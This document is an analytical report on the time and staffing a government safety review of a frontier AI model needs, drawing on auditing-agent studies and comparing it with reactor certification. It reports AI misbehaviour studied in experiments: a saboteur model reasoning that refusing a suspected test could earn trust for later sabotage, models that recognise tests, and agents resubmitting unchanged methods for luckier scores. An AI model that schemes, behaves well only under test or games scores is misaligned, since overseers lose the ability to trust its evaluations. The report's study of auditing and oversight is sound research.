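A person who has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, but an AI agent can start over any number of times. Working alone, Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective from the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings.

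Fully independent attempts could have done better. If each has a 13% chance of success, and someone recognises the right answer whenever it appears, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

This gives 43% for four attempts, 75% for ten and 98% for thirty. Anthropic's pooled agents therefore did about as well as four independent agents with a perfect judge. Perhaps many of them fixated on the same wrong idea, or some found the right answer but the step that combined their findings left it out. A real review could have both problems.

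The two rates may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. On a broader set of faults, another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. But it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

### How much a better tool is worth

Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on many more models. They trained 56 models, using four training recipes to plant each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, or word fragments. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each combination of model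 and tool set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. The worst tool, which adjusted the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

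Detection therefore varied by a factor of 2.6 under the same limit on the agent's own writing. But total effort wasn't equal. The limit excluded the tools' output and the second model's work, so the best tool also used more computing power.

For some faults, a good tool helped as much as dozens of extra attempts. One group of models criticised specific laws on AI. On one version of the model, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with either of two better tools. If attempts were independent, the agent would need 43 attempts with chat alone to have the same chance of success as one attempt with a better tool, and someone would have to sort through the 430 guesses they produced.

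No tool worked on every model. On the hardest quarter of the models, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A reviewer who had tested a tool only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works on the harder ones.

Tools that read internal activity were also less useful than their role in the Marks game might suggest. They helped on some models, but the best ones did worse than the best tools for prompting from outside. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on a different task in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Agents had to predict how a model's behaviour would change when someone edited its prompt, and those with activity-reading tools did no better than those that only read the transcript.

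These negative results help narrow down which kinds of access are useful to auditors. Permission to train the model helped in the sandbagging game, and searching the training data helped in the Marks game. But access to a model's internal activity may add little until auditors know how to form a good hypothesis from what they see.

### Copies with the same blind spot

The fault-finding curve assumes that reviewers miss faults independently. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) directly check this assumption for copies of one AI model.

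Researchers trained small statistical models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each person. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of an established risk factor, and mixed these with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, in separate sessions, and could only query them for predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, or 96%.

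The three attempts on a model always agreed, so all three failures concerned the same flaw. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 24 chance of missing a flaw, all three would miss a given one only about once in 14,000 times:

(1/24)³ = 1/13,824

All three copies missed the same one of the 24 flaws, and together they found exactly as many flaws as one copy would have. A single missed flaw can't establish how strongly copies share errors in general.

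An ordinary computer script found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage in the comparison because Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw they had planted. The result still suggests that a different kind of check that takes little compute can be more useful than another copy of the same auditor.

Using another company's model may not provide that difference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research projects to an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated one of the projects with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The second agent reproduced nearly all of the first one's failures.

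The stroke audits show how short a parallel audit can be when the task suits it. The median attempt took 16 minutes and the longest 32. With enough computing power, all 96 attempts could have finished in about half an hour. But the audited models had only 25 inputs and gave an exact number for every query. A frontier AI model accepts almost any text, and an auditor often has to judge whether its reply is a problem.

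### Many attempts or one long investigation

Suppose an auditor has 20 hours of computing time. An agent can find a fault in four hours of continuous work, but only if it starts with the right hypothesis. It does so 40% of the time and never switches hypotheses.

| Use of the 20 hours | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| One investigation of 20 hours | 40% |
| Five separate investigations of 4 hours | 92% |
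| Twenty separate investigations of 1 hour | 0% |

Separate investigations help because each one is a new chance to start well, as long as each has enough time to finish. If all five agents always chose the same starting hypothesis, their chance of success would fall back to 40%. An agent that could recognise a dead end and start again would also change the comparison, because it could try several ideas in one long investigation.

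The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had trouble doing this. They had six days for each project. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after about five. The other also settled early and finished with 59% of its budget for AI use unspent. A longer deadline would probably have changed little for either agent. Anthropic's investigator agent had a similar weakness, and separate attempts are most promising for overcoming it.

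Agents gain more from earlier results when every attempt gets a quick, informative score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train known faults out of small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They posted their results and code to a shared forum, so each could build on what the others had tried.

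In a test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they shared results through a forum and 17.1% when they did not. This is evidence for combining parallel work with repeated exchange, but each figure comes from a single run. The baseline for another comparison in the same set was 29.4%, so runs may differ by as much as the forum's apparent benefit.

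Sharing results can also lead agents to the same idea. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one basic approach, which was already prominent in the published literature. This did no obvious harm, because variety of ideas didn't correlate with performance, and giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers didn't help. But the agents were trying to improve a known score. Auditors looking for an unknown fault have more reason to value variety, because they can't use a score to find a fault it doesn't measure.

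None of these experiments compares one long audit with many short ones on the same faults and with an equal budget. The best guess from them is that agents should work separately while forming hypotheses, then run longer investigations and share results once there is a way to tell which leads are good.

### Using computing power in place of experts

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The ideas covered seven of the study's ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

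The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods for each fault. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates success. If all the methods were equally good and random errors had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average.

Some agents exploited this noise. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The researchers reported none of the 39 as successes, and they also checked the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Reviewers who rely on automated repairs would need similar checks, because more attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

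The most relevant result for the length of a review is that many cycles of repair and retest can fit into three days, at least for faults that a computer can score. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 sets of training data, or roughly one every 70 minutes. The best set raised the early version's score in an automated behaviour test to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. A fault that appears only after days of work would make each cycle much longer.

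The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is fairer because the agents repaired faults that people had already identified and learned to measure. Much of a reviewer's job is to find faults that nobody has identified yet.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research with no score to guide it. They gave it the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use and further credit for experiments. The agent handled all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to its computing environment and hundreds of experiments. But the original authors, who graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, rejected both, with scores of one and two out of six.

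Further rounds of criticism didn't fix the work. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and they struggled to tell the most damaging objections from minor ones.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result shouldn't be taken as a lasting limit on what agents can do. So far, though, there is good evidence that computing power can replace many hours of engineering and repeated testing, but much less evidence that it can replace an expert who decides what to investigate and when the evidence is good enough.

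### Models that recognise a test

More testing is less useful if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which advanced models behaved differently during evaluation. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one of the saboteurs considered in its written reasoning whether an unauthorised request was a test, then refused it. It reasoned that refusing might earn trust it could use for sabotage later.

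If a model recognises only some tests as tests, reviewers can compensate by using more computing to run more of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks. Reviewers need about 300 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model recognises a random 90% of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, they need about 3,000, which is still practical if each run takes little computing.

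But whether a model recognises a scenario as a test may depend on the scenario. If it always recognises nine out of ten, repeating those nine will never expose the fault. Reviewers have to run the tenth more times, without knowing which one it is, or write more realistic scenarios.

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic has updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, and has added 70 new scenarios. Reviewers could also examine records of a model's real work inside the company, but most outside evaluators lack the access to do so.

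The audit that classified all five models correctly in two hours offers little reassurance on this point, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained their saboteur models to recognise tests or hide their aims. They suggest future work on models that do.

### The time people spend checking

Automated audits can produce findings faster than people can check them. In the stroke-model study, GPT-6 Astra's 96 audits produced 1,089 problem reports that Liu and Yang could check, or about 11 per audit. Of these, 60% failed a check the researchers had specified in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all checkable reports described problems the researchers couldn't find in the model.

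A program checked the findings in that study, because GPT-6 Astra had to submit them in a fixed format. If a person had spent ten minutes on each report, checking would have taken about 180 hours, roughly seven times as long as the audits. Reviewers can save a lot of time by requiring findings that a computer can test, but they can't do this for every kind of fault.

Summaries save time too, but they can hide the most important evidence. Treutlein and colleagues' automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. It had given high scores to individual transcripts in which the other two committed sabotage, but those scores barely changed the averages. For example, if ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 3, the average is 3.03.

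The human auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts. Two hours allowed less than four seconds per transcript, so the auditor could not have read them all. The agent searched and the auditor interpreted the evidence, so neither the two hours nor the computing time alone describes the effort behind the result.

Open-ended work is even harder to check quickly. Kirgis and colleagues limited their study to two papers partly because grading each one took experts days. Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe each method before seeing its results, so that people could understand it without rerunning the experiment, though someone still has to read the descriptions.

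Software companies already face this problem with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that had told its developers to double their output. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

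On these figures, the number of changes that people at the company reviewed still rose about 2.4 times, but the number without a human review rose about ninefold. The company kept up by letting more changes skip its human reviewers, who had not become faster.

AI-written changes also took 22% longer from start to finish, after adjusting for size, author and month. They received more human comments but went through no extra rounds of revision. A larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The two results may differ because companies organise reviews differently, but neither suggests that AI-written work needs less human attention.

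In an AI review that relied on automated auditors, most findings could likewise pass from one program to another. The company's figures cover only how many changes people reviewed and how long the reviews took, so they don't show whether more faults got through as a result.

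## A worked schedule for a six-week AI review

NRC staff spent an average of 179,395 hours on each completed reactor certification. A person working 40 hours a week has 240 hours in six weeks, so an AI review with the same total would need

179,395 / 240 ≈ 750 reviewers

A real team would have to be larger, to allow for training, waiting and coordination.

### How many reviewers there are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. It calls itself the world's largest team dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI in a 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. If 100 of its staff worked only on the review for six weeks, they would put in 24,000 hours, or 13% of the reactor average.

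The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models together employ 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

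The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, describes its duties but not its size, which can be roughly estimated from its budget. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the centre's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 if it had no other expenses. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the centre's earlier name, reports that the British institute has more than three times its staff, so an estimate of about 30 is reasonable.

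| Public body | Technical or safety staff | Hours in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 | 24,000 |
| AI Office safety unit (EU) | More than 40 | 9,600 |
| CAISSI (US) | About 30, estimated | 7,200 |
| Together | About 170 | 40,800 |

The three bodies together could supply less than a quarter of the hours, and only if they reviewed nothing else.

Finding 750 technical staff would probably be harder than paying them. At IFP's rate, they would cost about $260 million a year, three times the budget IFP recommends for the American centre, which is a lot for one office but little for a national government. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre's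 recruitment notice, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, refers to a "severe shortage of candidates".

Current American AI reviews are far smaller than a reactor certification. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its appropriations for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 and a separate government loan total $40 million, so it spent less than $1 million per evaluation on average. At the NRC's hourly rate, the average reactor certification would cost about $57 million.

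### Why equal hours wouldn't mean equal depth

Even if a government found 750 qualified reviewers, they could achieve either more or less in an hour than NRC reviewers do.

A six-week AI review could achieve more than an NRC review in one respect, because testers can run the finished product, or something close to it, thousands of times. The NRC usually reviews a design before anyone has built the reactor, so its staff rely on calculations and on tests of individual parts. But engineers understand why a valve opens much better than anyone understands why a model gives a particular answer, so it is harder to predict what the model will do outside the tests.

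AI reviewers also have fewer settled standards to check against. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even in tasks as simple as booking a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). At the end of November 2026, the British government announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards "for discussion", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Until regulators agree on such standards, reviewers will have to spend some of their time deciding what counts as a pass.

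The hazards differ too. NRC reviewers look mainly for ways a plant could release radioactive material. An AI model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or it could act against its developer's instructions, and the danger depends partly on what its users do. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which AISI warned that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Reviewers could spend thousands of hours confirming that a developer had applied those techniques correctly without learning whether the techniques were good enough.

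### The schedule

A smaller team is more realistic, so suppose that 40 people review one model. They start with the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The schedule is illustrative and uses calendar days.

| Step | Days | When it can start | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the safety case | 5 | Day 1 | Assumption |
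| Capability tests | 7 | Day 1 | Six days for the longest task, as in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and an assumed day for reading results |
| Tests of safeguards | 7 | After the reading | Taylor and colleagues' first 160 person-hours, about a week for four people |
| Examination of training records | 10 | After the reading | Assumption |
| Combining the findings | 3 | After all tests and records | Assumption |
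| Developer repairs | 5 per round | After the findings, or a failed retest | 60 hours of automated repair work in Chen and colleagues' study, and an assumed two and a half days for approval |
| Retesting | 3 per round | After each repair | Assumption |
| Decision | 4 | After the last retest | Assumption |

The cited durations are only loosely comparable, because Taylor's auditors were looking for models that hid their abilities, and Chen's agents were repairing faults that a computer could score.

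The capability tests run while reviewers read the safety case. The safeguard tests and the examination of training records run together afterwards, and the records take longer. With r rounds of repair, the review therefore takes

5 + 10 + 3 + 8r + 4 = 22 + 8r days

One round takes 30 days, which would just fit the limit in the American executive order. Three rounds take 46 days, slightly more than six weeks, and six rounds take ten weeks. If all 40 people worked full time for the 46 days, they would spend about 10,500 hours, or 6% of the hours spent on the average reactor certification.

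With ten times the staff and computing power, the reviewers still need three days for reading, down from five, because someone has to understand the whole argument. The records take three days and the safeguard tests four. The capability tests still take six because of the longest task. Each retest takes one day. The developer needs the same five days for each repair, and combining the findings and deciding take as long as before.

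| Reviewers' resources | One round | Three rounds | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 30 days | 46 days | 70 days |
| Ten times the staff and computing | 20 days | 32 days | 50 days |

So multiplying the resources by ten cuts the duration by about a third. That brings a three-round review under six weeks, but a six-round review still takes more than seven. The larger team would have 400 people, more than twice as many as the three public bodies have combined.

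### Which assumption matters most

Doubling each assumption in turn shows how much the 46-day result depends on it.

| Assumption doubled | Days added |
|---|---|
| Number of rounds, from 3 to 6 | 24 |
| Length of each repair | 15 |
| Examination of training records | 10 |
| Length of each retest | 9 |
| Reading the safety case | 5 |
| Tests of safeguards | 4 |
| Decision | 4 |
| Combining the findings | 3 |
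| Capability tests | 0 |

The number of rounds is the assumption with the largest effect and the least evidence behind it. Developers rarely disclose how many times they repaired and retested a model before release.

The number probably depends on how many faults the reviewers find. If each repair has an even chance of passing its retest, the developer will fix a single fault within three rounds 88% of the time. With ten independent faults that it repairs at the same time, the chance that all of them pass within three rounds is

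(1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A review that finds more faults therefore tends to last longer. Adding reviewers can shorten the first half of the schedule and lengthen the second.

### More people and more computing

IFP comes close to the view that effort can replace time. It argues that the number of staff building tests for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack could grow much further before returns diminished, and that finished tests can run for many years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the American centre into law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. Neither claims that a large six-week review would match one lasting several years.

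A better argument for their side is that computing power can replace some of the rounds. Suppose that each repair has a one-in-three chance of passing. A developer that tries one repair at a time will need three rounds on average. If it tries five at once, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

It then needs an average of 1.15 rounds, and the review takes about 31 days instead of 46. Trying five versions of a repair is far easier with software than with a reactor valve.

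The calculation depends on the five repairs failing for different reasons. That is doubtful if the agents converge on one approach, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for sycophancy. If all five repairs share a mistake, they will fail together and the developer will be back to three rounds. The selected repair would also need a fresh test, in case it passed by luck.

IFP may also be too optimistic about how long tests last. Some of Irregular's hacking tests are already too easy for GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that by February 2026, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If that continued for three years, AI could complete tasks more than 100 times longer. Evaluators may have to keep building harder tests.

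Developers can also speed up their part. If the developer cut each repair to two days and the reviewers had ten times their original resources, six rounds would take 32 days. The case for a deep review in six weeks is strong for faults that are easy to measure and repair.

### Steps that have to wait

Brundage and colleagues give the clearest support for a minimum duration for AI reviews, because the high-assurance audits they describe take years, and some of that time is spent waiting for companies to make decisions.

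Long tasks can have a similar effect on the schedule. The three-day retest leaves out the six-day task from the capability tests. If a fault appears only near the end of that task, reviewers must rerun it after every repair, and each retest takes seven days. Three rounds then take 58 days. With ten times the staff and computing, they still take 47 days, because the extra resources can't shorten the six-day run.

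This problem could get worse as models take on longer tasks. But a model may finish much faster than a person, so a task that would take someone a month doesn't necessarily add a month to the review.

Reviewers also have to read what an agent did during a long run. Kapoor said that evaluators used to check only whether an agent's flight booking was correct, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and choose what to examine closely. Such tools could shorten the reading, though someone still has to check the interpretation.

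Some information comes only from use, so a regulator might allow a limited release and wait 30 days before deciding. This would extend the three-round review to 76 days.

If a repair and retest together took one day, however, even a six-round review would take 28 days. The minimum duration may therefore be well under six weeks for faults that developers can repair and retest quickly.

### Access, expertise and independence

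METR and Apollo Research have both argued that outsiders can't answer some questions without deep access to a company's systems. The schedule shows how a review's duration can hide a lack of access. If the developer refuses to share its training records, the reviewers skip the ten-day examination. They can then combine their findings as soon as the safeguard tests end, so a three-round review takes 43 days instead of 46.

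To estimate the value of those three days, suppose tests can reveal 60% of a model's serious faults, the other 40% are visible only in the training records, and reviewers find 70% of the faults they can see.

| Review | Serious faults found |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 42% |
| Tests only, with a second, independent set of equal quality | 55% |
| One set of tests and the training records | 70% |

Even unlimited testing could not find more than 60% of the faults without the records. These percentages are invented, and access to the records would help less if few faults were visible only there.

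Sometimes reviewers can't get the model at all. AISI had staff and priority use of government supercomputers, but it reported in September 2026 that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. More staff or a later deadline would not have helped AISI review Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic kept the model inside the US.

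Access is sometimes better than this. Edwards reports that developers often give the American centre models with reduced or no safeguards so that it can measure the models' dangerous abilities. This helps with the capability tests, but the centre would need other kinds of access to examine how a developer trained the model.

It can be hard to find reviewers who are both expert and independent. A government that suddenly needed 750 reviewers would probably have to borrow many of them from AI developers. Kratsios suggested recruiting talented people for temporary "tours of duty", and some of them might expect to return to the companies they had reviewed. The FAA accepts a similar problem when it delegates findings to Boeing's staff.

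Public reviewers can also come under political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money and influence. If officials did mute a finding, the total review hours would still include the time spent on it, even though the public learned nothing from that work.

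The case for access is strongest when reviewers have a specific question they can't answer from outside. It is less convincing as an argument that calendar time and reviewer hours don't matter in general, because even reviewers with full access need enough of both to use it.

### If a newer model arrives first

A long review may end after the developer has replaced the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A three-round review that began on September 3 would have ended on October 19. A six-round review would have ended on November 12, after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

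This is a good reason to shorten a review, but the later rounds are still needed because people may keep using the old model and the new one may share its faults. Reviewers can also reuse some of their work. According to the NRC's Sampson, staff have already completed much of the safety review for applications that combine an approved reactor design with an approved site (American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff*). NRC staff expect to spend about 5,000 hours reviewing a large power increase at an existing reactor, down from about 8,000 in recent years. Even 8,000 hours is less than 5% of the time spent on the average certification.

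Suppose reuse cuts the reading from five days to two and the examination of training records from ten to four. Three rounds then take 40 days instead of 46. The saving is small because the safeguard tests still take a week and the repairs still have to be made one after another.

Reusing earlier conclusions is also riskier for AI. An engineer can list the parts of a reactor that will change when its power output increases, but a developer may not know all the ways further training has changed a model. Reviewers therefore have to repeat some tests to find out which earlier conclusions still hold.

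### Starting during training

Reviewers could avoid part of the delay by starting before the model is finished. If they read a draft safety case and examined the training records during training, they could begin both sets of tests as soon as the final model was ready. The remaining work would take

7 + 3 + 8r + 4 = 14 + 8r days

Three rounds would then take 38 days and fit within six weeks. If the developer completed two of the rounds on earlier versions, only 22 days would remain. But later training could undo a repair, so the reviewers would have to check for the earlier faults in their final tests.

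If the reviewers began 90 days before training ended, the three-round review would last 128 days, but the developer would wait only 38 days for a decision after finishing the model. Staff-hours might rise, because the reviewers would examine versions that the developer later discarded. Working inside the company for longer could improve the reviewers' access and expertise, but they would also spend more time depending on a developer that, as the Associated Press notes, can limit what evaluators see.
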